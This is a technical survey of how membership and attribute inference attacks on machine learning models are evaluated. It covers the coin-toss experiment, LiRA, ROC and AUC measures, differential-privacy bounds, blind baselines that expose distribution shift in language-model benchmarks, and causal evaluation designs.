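# Evaluating membership and attribute inference attacks: test sets, success measures and reporting

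## What the attacks infer and how their success is scored

A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training set, the examples from which the model learned. An attribute inference attack guesses an unknown field of a record, such as a diagnosis, from the record's other fields and the model. Researchers mostly run these attacks on their own models, using the attack's success to judge how much a model leaks about its training data and whether a defence reduces the leakage. Whether these judgements are trustworthy depends on the choice of test records and the measure of success.

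*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why membership inference can be harmful even though the attacker already holds the record. First, some datasets contain only people who share a sensitive trait. The first attacks, by Homer and colleagues in 2008, targeted medical studies with a case group and a control group, where membership in the case group meant having the disease. Shokri and colleagues extended the attacks to machine learning models in 2017. Second, membership is the simplest thing a model can leak, so a successful attack is an early sign of worse problems, such as the recovery of whole training records.

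### The membership experiment

To put a number on an attack, an evaluator needs an experiment with a known right answer. The standard one goes like this:

1. Draw a record at random from the population of interest.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, add the record to the training set, which makes it a member. On tails, leave it out, which makes it a non-member.
3. Train the model.
4. Show the attacker the model and the record, but not the coin.
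5. Take the attacker's guess: member or non-member.

The evaluator repeats this many times and counts the correct guesses. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses almost exactly this form and treats it as a randomised trial, in which inclusion in the training set is the treatment and the attack's output is the outcome. In the older version, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), the evaluator trains the model first and then flips the coin to decide whether the attacker's record comes from the training set or is drawn fresh from the population. The order makes no difference as long as the training sets have the same size, as Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey that recasts the field's many definitions as games between an evaluator and an attacker.

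With the coin toss, an attacker who ignores the model can do no better than chance, so any success above 50% must come from the model. Small changes to the experiment can break this guarantee. One such change, which some evaluators make, is to draw non-members only from records outside the training set. Suppose that half the population consists of copies of one common record and the rest are all different (the example is adapted from Salem and colleagues). A training set of any reasonable size almost certainly contains the common record, so under this rule that record almost never appears as a non-member. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever it appears will identify half the members with almost no false positives, without looking at the model.

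The experiment also has to specify what the attacker can see. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while a white-box attacker can also see the model's parameters. Most evaluations assume that the attacker has black-box access, knows the training method and has similar data. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026), white-box access adds little because a record's final loss is already the best single predictor of membership.

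Attribute inference has a similar setup. In the version Yeom and colleagues defined, the evaluator again draws a record and tosses a coin to decide its membership, but the attacker receives only part of the record and must guess the rest. In the case they analyse, the attacker knows part of a patient's medical record and wants the patient's genotype. The attacker fills in each possible genotype, gets the model's prediction, and measures how far it is from the patient's known outcome. The attacker then guesses the genotype that best combines a small error with a high frequency in the population.

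Their score for this attack is its accuracy on members minus its accuracy on non-members. They subtract the latter because a useful model captures patterns that hold for everybody, and those patterns help an attacker guess the genotype of people who were never in the training data. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024), by contrast, the record is always in the training set, and the evaluator draws the hidden field at random from a known distribution. The attack should then be compared with a guess made without the model.

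### The loss attack and LiRA

Nearly every membership attack gives the record a score and guesses "member" when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on that record, with the sign reversed. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label (its confidence). A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The attack needs one query per record and uses the same threshold for all records.

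The weakness is using a single loss threshold for every example. A clear photograph of a truck gets a low loss from any decent model, whether or not it was in the training set. An odd or mislabelled picture gets a high loss from models that never saw it and a moderate loss from models that did. A moderate loss is therefore strong evidence that the odd picture was in the training set, while even a very low loss is hardly any evidence that the truck was.

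The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this by comparing the model's confidence on a record with what it would normally be with and without training on that record. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) bases the attack on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which states that the best test between two hypotheses, at any given false alarm rate, compares how probable the observation is under each. Here the hypotheses are that the model's training set contained the record and that it did not. Nobody can compute the probability of an entire neural network under either hypothesis, so LiRA uses only the model's confidence on the record, and estimates how that confidence is distributed under each hypothesis by training many models with and without the record.

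The attacker trains many shadow models (some papers call them reference models). These are models of the same kind as the target, trained on random samples of similar data, and half of them see the record during training while half do not. The attacker doesn't need a new batch of shadow models for each record. One batch can serve thousands of records if the training sets are drawn so that each record falls into half of them.

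Each shadow model then yields a confidence p on the record. Confidences cluster near 0 and 1 and do not follow a bell curve, so LiRA applies the logit transform, log(p/(1−p)), which maps 0.5 to 0, 0.99 to about 4.6 and 0.9999 to about 9.2. The transformed values look roughly Gaussian. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the record and another to those from models trained without it. The attacker then queries the target model, transforms its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A large ratio suggests that the record was in the target model's training data.

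Two invented records show how LiRA differs from the loss attack. An odd picture's transformed confidence averages 6 when a model was trained on it and 2 when it was not. An easy picture's averages are 7 and 6.5, and every standard deviation is 1. If the target model scores 5.5 on the odd picture and 7 on the easy one, the losses are about 0.004 and 0.001, so the loss attack ranks the easy picture as the more likely member. LiRA's ratios are about 400 for the odd picture, which is strong evidence of membership, and 1.1 for the easy one, which is almost no evidence.

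This is the online version of LiRA. Its drawback is that the attacker must train new models after learning which record to test. The offline version uses only shadow models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It fits one Gaussian instead of two and measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. The observed value for the odd picture is 3.5 standard deviations above the non-member average, and a non-member would score at least that high about once in 4,000 times, whereas the value for the easy picture is only half a standard deviation above, which a non-member would reach nearly a third of the time.

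Both versions take a lot of computing. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. A model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took them about six minutes to train, so training 256 takes roughly a day. With fewer than 64 models, the individual estimates of spread become so noisy that a single shared estimate works better. The attacker also usually draws all the shadow training sets from one limited pool of data, so the sets overlap, the shadow models come out too similar, and the fitted Gaussians are too narrow. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes records look more exposed than they are.

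### From a table of guesses to a curve

Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these (invented) results:

| | Guess: "member" | Guess: "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 300 | 700 |
| 1,000 non-members | 100 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, here (30% + 90%)/2 = 60%. A coin toss would give 50%. Many papers instead report the membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR, here 20 percentage points. It carries the same information, since balanced accuracy is one half plus half the advantage. Three quarters of the 400 "member" verdicts in the table are correct, but that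 share depends on the equal set sizes and would drop if members were rare.

All these figures belong to one threshold. If the evaluator raises it, the attack might label only 20 members and 1 non-member as members, which gives a TPR of 2%, an FPR of 0.1% and a balanced accuracy just under 51%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The threshold used in the table gives the point (10%, 30%), and the stricter one gives (0.1%, 2%). An attack that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. On linear axes, the region below an FPR of 1% is a thin strip at the left edge, so Carlini and colleagues draw both axes on a logarithmic scale.

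The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number, without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

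Yeom and colleagues proved that a crude attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly, has an advantage equal to the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model in the LiRA paper classified all its training images and 92% of unseen ones correctly. Against that model, the crude attack has a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 92% and a balanced accuracy of 54%. Because the attack's advantage grows with the accuracy gap, people first suspected that leakage came from overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data.

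Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 by adding one component at a time and measuring the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The plain loss attack scored 0.0%. Using a separate threshold for each record raised this to 1.7%, adding the logit transform raised it to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the model on mirrored and shifted copies of the image raised it to 8.4%. The offline version scored slightly lower, at 7.1%, but it needs no new training once the target record is known, so an evaluator with many records to test could reasonably choose it.

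Results on other models are more modest. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly on text. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from about 0.55 to just under 0.70. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they made two passes over half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same. For image and tabular classifiers, Jebreel and Sánchez found LiRA much weaker once the model's owner applied standard measures against overfitting. LiRA is still the usual benchmark for a strong attack, at least for evaluators who can train more than a hundred shadow models.

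### The bound from differential privacy

An attack can show only that a model leaks at least a certain amount. An upper limit on leakage has to come from a proof, and differential privacy (DP) supplies one. DP is a property of a randomized training procedure, usually one that adds noise. A procedure satisfies DP with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible trained models, the probability that training on the first dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the second, plus δ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) sets out this definition and its variants. In one variant, two datasets differ in one record if one of them has an extra record. In another, they differ if one record is replaced with a different one.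 The same ε means different things in the two variants.

The link to membership inference takes one step. Let the set in question be all the models on which a given attack would guess "member" for a given record. With the record in the data, the probability of landing in this set is the TPR, and without it the FPR. So:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most about 0.27%. At an FPR of 10%, the limit is about 27%. At 50%, the formula gives more than 100%, but the same argument with the two datasets swapped caps the TPR at about 82%. Together, the two limits allow a balanced accuracy of at most 73%. Yeom and colleagues' early bound, an advantage of at most e^ε − 1, is much looser. At ε = 1 it allows an advantage of 1.7, although no attack's advantage can exceed 1.

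The inequality holds for every dataset, record, attack and threshold, not just on average. In the terms of Salem and colleagues, DP corresponds to a membership experiment in which the attacker also chooses the dataset and the record. The coin experiment instead draws records at random, so the success rate there can be low even if an attacker could identify a few records almost every time.

Because the inequality has no exceptions, one clear violation refutes a privacy claim. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how auditors rearrange the inequality to get a lower limit on ε from an attack's measured rates. If we ignore sampling error and set δ to 0, the table's point (10%, 30%) has a ratio of 3 and rules out any ε below 1.1. The stricter threshold, with 2% against 0.1%, has a ratio of 20 and rules out any ε below 3.0, even though its balanced accuracy was barely above chance.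 These checks are useful because programmers do make mistakes when implementing DP. Annamalai and colleagues cite work which found that most implementations of the Sparse Vector Technique, a well-known building block, were not differentially private at all.

### Four uses, four questions

People use the same few numbers for at least four purposes. One is to compare attacks, which means keeping the model and the test records fixed and measuring which attack extracts more information from them. Another is to compare defences, which means changing the training procedure and measuring how much information still leaks to an attacker who adapts to each defence, and how much accuracy the model loses.

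An audit concerns one model or one training procedure. It may be part of a data protection assessment or a test of a DP claim, and *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) adds a newer task, checking that a model has "unlearned" a record that the model's owner promised to delete. The auditor should decide what to hold fixed based on the case. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four versions of the membership experiment: one averages over models and records, one fixes the model, one fixes the record, and one fixes both the record and the rest of the dataset. Each measures a different kind of leakage. A success rate from the first version does not measure leakage from the particular model a hospital is about to release, and it is even less informative about the risk to one of the hospital's patients.

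The fourth use is as evidence that a company trained on particular data, for instance in a copyright dispute. This is the hardest of the four uses. The claimant did not train the model or randomly select which documents went into its training data, and the question concerns a few specific documents. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found in tests that a developer can disrupt the attacks by paraphrasing the training text while preserving its meaning and usefulness for training. False positives are also possible. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a high score may come from near-copies of a document elsewhere in the training data, in which case it does not prove that the model's owner used the claimant's own copy.

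## Drawing members and non-members from the same distribution

In the coin-toss experiment, chance decides which records the model trains on, so members and non-members differ only by luck. Often, however, somebody else has already trained the model, and the evaluator has to gather likely members and likely non-members afterwards. If the two sets differ for a reason unrelated to training, an attack can use that difference to separate them, and a high success rate then reflects how the evaluator collected the data. This problem, called distribution shift, undermined much of the early work on membership inference against large language models.

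### What "balanced" can mean

Papers often call a test set "balanced", which sometimes means only that it has as many members as non-members. The word can also mean that the members and non-members come from the same distribution, or that they are equally difficult, so that a model trained on neither would predict both equally well.

Equal numbers are easy to arrange and do nothing for the other two properties. Take 1,000 Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and 1,000 about events in 2023. Anyone who can read a date can sort them. Using 100 of the newer articles instead of 1,000 would change neither the TPR nor the FPR of this trick, because each rate concerns only one of the sets. (The ratio matters for other reasons, which a later section covers.)

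The loss attack can score above chance just because one set is harder to predict than the other. Suppose a language model trained on neither set has an average loss of 2.0 on the "members" and 2.4 on the "non-members", perhaps because the non-members discuss newer events. If the losses in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss attack gets an AUC of 0.71.

Equal difficulty doesn't guarantee the same distribution either. A set of English texts and a set of French texts could have the same average loss, but an attack that uses more than the loss would still tell them apart. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, warn about this for attacks that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Embeddings are very good at separating different kinds of data, whether or not a model trained on that data.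 It is better to draw both sets from the same distribution, which also makes them equally difficult, apart from sampling error.

### Where the shift comes from

Members and non-members most often differ in distribution because they come from different periods. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for attacks on language models, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. For a model trained between those dates, the labels are probably right, but pages about events nearly always contain dates. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a rule that extracts the dates from each text and classifies it as a member if the latest is before 2023. Without querying a model, the rule found 52.3% of the members at an FPR of 5%. The best published attack,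 which does query a model, found 43.2% at the same FPR.

Narrowing the time gap between members and non-members helps, but even a one-month gap can leave detectable differences. One benchmark compares papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in February 2023 with those posted in March 2023. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, and the computer vision conference ICCV had its submission deadline on March 8.

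A second cause is that non-members are not sampled in exactly the same way as members. One benchmark uses old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Its members are books added to the library before February 2019, and its non-members are books added later. The builders kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that the publication dates would match. But the library had changed its standard preface in the meantime, and links that used to end in .htm now ended in .html. Das and colleagues used such traces in the first 1,000 characters to identify 55.1% of the members at an FPR of 1%, about three times as many as the best attack. With only the book text, they still identified 16.6%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, cut off the first and last tenth of each book, and a classifier based on word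 counts still reached an AUC of 0.89. Among other differences, the books added later contained fewer old-fashioned spellings and racial slurs.

Two sets can match on average but differ in their rare records. LAION-MI, a benchmark of images with captions, was designed to avoid a shift between members and non-members. Its non-members came from a non-English part of the same web collection as the members. They passed the same image quality filter, their captions were machine-translated into English, and the benchmark kept only a subset that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members. But 0.3% of the member captions contain a non-breaking space, which the translation program cannot produce, and none of the non-member captions do. By combining many such rare strings, Das and colleagues found 8.9% of the members at an FPR of 1%, whereas the best attack had found 2.5%. Such a difference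 has little effect on an average measure like AUC. If a rule flags 8.9% of members and 1% of non-members, and the remaining records are indistinguishable, the AUC is only 0.54.

### The blind baseline test

All these tricks are blind baselines, which means they guess membership without any access to the model. An evaluator can use the same idea to check a test set before running an attack:

1. Convert each record into features without using the target model. For text, the usual choice is a count of how often each word appears (a "bag of words"). For images, Emelyanov and colleagues use colour histograms and measures of texture, and for audio they use measures of pitch, loudness and rhythm.
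2. Split the records at random into, say, five parts.
3. Train a simple classifier on four of the parts to predict which records are members. Logistic regression or a set of shallow decision trees will do.
4. Measure its AUC on the fifth part. Repeat until each part has served once as the test part, and average the results. This is cross-validation.
5. Compare the average with 0.5. If both sets come from the same distribution, there is nothing for the classifier to learn, and its AUC should be 0.5 give or take some noise.

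The classifier must be trained and scored on different records. Otherwise, with enough words to choose from, it could always find some combination that appears only in the members, such as their exact text. Related records also need to stay on the same side of the split. The BookMIA benchmark contains many excerpts from each book, so a classifier can learn the names of a book's characters from one excerpt and recognise them in another. Das and colleagues' blind classifier had an AUC of 0.914 on BookMIA. When they kept each author's books on one side of the split, the AUC fell to 0.803, which is still far above the chance level of 0.5.

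Whether an AUC above 0.5 is a concern depends on the size of the sets. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of the AUC under pure chance is about 0.013, so 0.52 is unremarkable and 0.55 is a warning. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a more careful check in *OpenLVLM-MIA*. They shuffle the membership labels 1,000 times and see how often chance alone produces an AUC as high as the real one. The TPR at a low FPR is also worth measuring, since the AUC can miss a difference in the tails.

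The classifier's most predictive features often show how the member and non-member sets differ. Meeus and colleagues found that years were the most predictive words on WikiMIA. In BookMIA, they found signs of a formatting change, such as "didn't" in one set and "did not" in the other. A benchmark of paper abstracts, which rarely contain dates, still gave an AUC of 0.60, partly because newer abstracts used "training" and "github" more often.

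### Benchmarks that failed

Das and colleagues ran blind baselines on eight published benchmarks for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, mostly from the web. They compared each result with the best published attack on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
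| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind baseline won every time, though some margins were tiny. Three of the benchmarks came from researchers who already knew about the problem. The two "temporal" sets were meant to demonstrate the effect of a time gap, and the month-against-month set was meant to remove it.

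The table shows that these benchmarks cannot establish whether an attack works, and it matters little whether the attack or the blind classifier scores higher. If a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.80 without the model, an attack's AUC of 0.80 is no evidence of leakage, and the same would be true if the classifier had reached only 0.78. A higher score for the blind classifier doesn't prove that the attack extracts nothing from the model, because the blind classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, which many of the attacks don't use. This limitation was a serious problem for the field because researchers had tested at least ten new attack methods on data collected in this way, by Meeus and colleagues' count, and others had used such data to judge unlearning methods and watermarks.

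Newer benchmarks did not fix this problem. In December 2025, Emelyanov and colleagues published blind results for several text and image benchmarks, including some recent ones. VL-MIA is a benchmark for models that process both images and text. Its Flickr part compares photos from the training data with photos taken after the model's training, and its DALL-E part compares real training images with AI-generated ones.

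| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | AUC | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard | AUC | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA text, 32 tokens | AUC | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA text, 64 tokens | AUC | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA Flickr | AUC | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA DALL-E | AUC | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| LAION-MI images | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Only the LAION-MI images appear to be drawn from the same distribution, since a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 1% is about what guessing gives. On the VL-MIA texts and WikiMIA-hard, the attack beats the blind baseline, but the gap can't be counted as leakage because the attack may be picking up differences between the member and non-member sets that word counts miss.

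A baseline that runs the attack itself is more convincing. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the records, the labels and the attack, but replaces the target model with one trained on entirely different data. Any accuracy the attack still has must come from the data, so only the additional accuracy on the real target counts as leakage. However, a second model that is similar enough in everything except its training records is hard to find. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) describes a method meant to work without one. The method uses the available non-members to learn how attack scores depend on a record's features, then estimates the scores that non-members from the members' distribution would have had. Even and colleagues treat the shift as confounding, as in a medical study without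 random assignment, and correct for it statistically. A later section explains this correction.

### Clean test sets for language models

It is better to avoid the shift altogether, which is possible when a model's developer has published the training data along with a random held-out portion. The Pile, for example, is a large collection of texts from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers, and researchers trained the open Pythia models on it. Meeus and colleagues ran their blind test on random splits from seven of its sources and got AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp and DataComp-LM, two projects that trained models on random samples from much larger web collections, so the rest of each collection can supply non-members.

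*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds clean sets without a held-out portion. It uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers of open models often save during training. If the training data are in random order, the records before and after a checkpoint come from the same distribution, so the evaluator can attack the checkpoint with the earlier records as members and the later ones as non-members. The method works on any open model with public data and saved checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used it to test about half a dozen published attacks on Pythia and OLMo models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

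The training order has to be random. Developers now commonly save the best data for the end of training, which breaks this assumption. The evaluator's choice of members also matters, because Hayes and colleagues found that records seen late in training tend to be easier to detect than records seen early.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the shift by taking members from the Pile's training data and non-members from its test data. They ran five attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. One was the plain loss attack, and the others adjusted the loss for how difficult the text is. For example, the reference attack subtracts the loss of a second language model, and Min-K% Prob uses only the least expected tokens (words or word fragments). No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, which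 is a special case.

They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. Against the largest model, the AUC of the reference attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796, and that of the loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.680. The model and the attacks were unchanged, so these increases are direct evidence of the effect of a time gap.

Meeus and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. On six sources from the Pile, every attack had an AUC between 0.46 and 0.54. Min-K% Prob, whose inventors had reported 0.74 on WikiMIA against a different model, scored between 0.49 and 0.53. Miyamoto and colleagues tested existing attacks on a model that processes images, which they had trained on public data only. With non-members from the same period and similar sources, the attacks again had AUCs of about 0.5.

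These results could mean that the models leak very little about individual training records, or that the attacks are too weak to detect what they leak. Duan and colleagues mostly suspected the first. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, usually about once, so a single text has little influence. Running LiRA might have settled the question, but it took too much compute for models of this size.

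Hayes and colleagues trained smaller models to test LiRA, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so the attack had no distribution shift to exploit. With 128 shadow models, LiRA had an AUC of 0.683 against a model with 140 million parameters, and doubling the number of shadow models hardly changed this. The best of Duan and colleagues' attacks had an AUC of 0.511 on the Pile against a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The Pythia model had trained on far more text, so the stronger attack doesn't explain the whole gap, but near-chance results from weak attacks don't prove that a model leaks nothing about its training data.

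LiRA was still not very reliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Training the model for more passes over the data strengthened the attack, as in the two-pass experiment described earlier, and after ten passes the AUC reached 0.797. Repetition also helps weaker attacks. Meeus and colleagues tested them on CroissantLLM, a model whose training data contained artificial texts that researchers had inserted repeatedly. The reference attack's AUC was 0.54 for texts inserted 10 times and 0.70 for texts inserted 1,000 times.

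### When a non-member nearly copies a member

Random assignment makes the two sets comparable, but evaluators still have to define what counts as a non-member. For example, a news agency's report may appear on two websites with slightly different wording. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, labelled "non-member", an attack that classifies the second version as a member is marked wrong, even though the model was trained on nearly the same text.

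Partial copies are very common. Duan and colleagues measured what share of a text's 7-grams, or runs of seven consecutive words, also appear in the training data. The average for Wikipedia non-members in the Pile is 32.5%, or about 63 of the 194 runs in a 200-word text. The average for GitHub is 76.9%. The matching runs can come from many different documents, so a high overlap doesn't always mean that the model saw a copy of the text, but it does blur the line between members and non-members.

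Near-copies of members among the non-members can lower an attack's AUC without changing how much the model leaks. For example, an attack might have an AUC of 0.80 when all the non-members are truly new to the model. If 30% of the non-members are instead near-copies of members and get the same scores as members, the attack can only guess between a member and a near-copy, so its AUC drops to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71.

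Edited copies can also produce the opposite result. Duan and colleagues replaced between 1 and 25 tokens in members with random ones and labelled the results as non-members. At a threshold where the loss attack flags 10% of ordinary non-members, it flagged almost none of the edited members, even with a single token changed. A random token in the middle of a sentence is so unlikely that it raises the loss of the whole text. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the loss attack flagged about 2.4% and the reference attack between 4% and 8%. The usual scoring treats these as excellent results because the attack makes few false positives, but they are misses for someone who wants to know whether a confidential product plan leaked, since a paraphrase of the plan gives away the same information.

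The right label for a near-copy therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A hospital that worries about what its model reveals about a patient should treat a lightly edited copy of the patient's record as a member. In a dispute over whether a developer used one particular file, such a copy is a non-member, and a high score cannot settle the dispute, as explained earlier for near-duplicate families. Where the evaluator controls the training, a good solution is to group near-copies and then toss one coin per group to decide whether to train on it, so that all versions of a text get the same label.

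Checking for exact copies is not enough to keep training images out of the non-member set. Miyamoto and colleagues checked that none of their non-member images were in the training data by comparing file hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a resized or recompressed copy of a training image would pass this check.

### When a filter changes the population

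Removing non-members that are near-copies of training data can do more harm than good. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data, the attacks looked much better. Meeus and colleagues later ran their blind test on the filtered sets, and the two teams' results together explain this apparent improvement. The "light" columns refer to a much milder filter, which removed only non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word runs with the training data.

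| Source | Loss attack AUC, light filter | Blind AUC, light filter | Loss attack AUC, strict filter | Blind AUC, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

For PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, the blind baseline gains as much from the strict filter as the attack does. The filter removed typical papers from the non-members but not from the members, so the two sets no longer came from the same distribution. Duan and colleagues themselves warned other researchers not to adopt the strict filter. The table also suggests why GitHub was the only source on which their attacks had seemed to work. So much code is copied that even the light filter leaves mainly outliers among the non-members, and the blind baseline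 does as well as the attack.

A filter does not bias the comparison if it applies the same rule to members and non-members and the rule ignores membership. Most DataComp models, for example, were trained only on records that passed a quality filter. Das and colleagues point out that the evaluator can apply the same filter to the non-members. The two sets then have the same distribution again, but the results hold only for records that pass the filter.

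This narrowing of the population is easy to overlook when a filter is meant to make the two sets look alike. Comparing papers from February with papers from March removes most of the time gap, and Meeus and colleagues found a blind AUC of only 0.534. But the members are now all papers from the last month before the cut-off, and the result may not hold for papers from the many years before that. Other methods select records until a classifier can no longer tell the sets apart, which tends to remove unusual records, and these may leak the most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 members are unusual, and an attack finds 40 of them and none of the other members, with no false positives. Its TPR is 4%. If the filter removes the 50 unusual members, the TPR is zero, and the evaluator might conclude that the model is safe for everyone.

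### What a passed blind test proves

If a blind test finds a difference between members and non-members, the attack's score cannot be taken at face value. If it finds none, the sets may still differ, because the test used only one kind of classifier, one set of features and a limited number of records. Meeus and colleagues therefore call the blind score a lower bound on the shift.

The result of a blind test can depend greatly on which features the classifier uses. Miyamoto and colleagues tested the DALL-E part of VL-MIA with embeddings from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and got a blind AUC of 0.729. Emelyanov and colleagues got 0.999 on the same benchmark with simple measures of colour and texture. LAION-MI passes when the classifier is given the images but fails when it is given the captions, so an attack that uses both could exploit the captions.

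Large test sets reveal small differences between members and non-members, and the evaluator then has to decide whether they matter. On the three matched image sets that Miyamoto and colleagues built, the blind AUCs were 0.515, 0.554 and 0.583. The last two are significantly above chance. Both of those sets took their non-members from a different web collection, while the first took them from the held-out part of the same dataset. A blind AUC of 0.58 barely weakens the finding that attacks score about 0.5, but it would be a serious problem for a paper that reported an attack with an AUC of 0.60.

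The test also cannot detect wrong labels. If half of the supposed non-members were in the training data, the two sets could look identical to any classifier, and a good attack would appear to fail. The test cannot show whether the records resemble the ones whose privacy is at stake, either.

Random assignment balances all features, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Evaluators who use it should still run a blind test, which takes little effort and can catch mistakes such as a filter applied to only one side. If membership was not assigned at random, passing the blind test is a reason to go on with the evaluation, but it is much weaker evidence than random assignment that members and non-members come from the same distribution.

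## Evaluations with many, one or no new training runs

Random assignment requires the evaluator to train at least one model. Often the evaluator has the resources to train only one, or cannot train any because the model belongs to someone else. Even and colleagues compare three designs: training a new model for each test record, training one model with many test records randomly assigned at once, and evaluating an already trained model on test sets collected afterwards. The second and third designs need fewer training runs but introduce errors that the first avoids.

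### Many runs: a randomised trial

The multi-run design repeats the coin-toss experiment hundreds or thousands of times. The base training set stays fixed, but each repetition uses a new test record and trains a new model.

Even and colleagues define leakage as the causal effect of including a record in the training data. This effect is the difference between the record's score from a model trained with it and its score from a model trained without it. The evaluator observes only one of these scores for each record. But because a coin flip decides which records are included, members and non-members are comparable, and the difference between their mean scores is a fair estimate of the average effect.

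The usual measures all have causal versions. The target population below is the population whose leakage the evaluator wants to know.

| Measure | Classical version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Membership advantage | Mean score of members minus mean score of non-members | Mean effect of inclusion on the score, over the target population |
| TPR at a threshold | Share of members that score above it | Share of the target population that would score above it if included |
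| FPR at a threshold | Share of non-members that score above it | Share of the target population that would score above it if left out |
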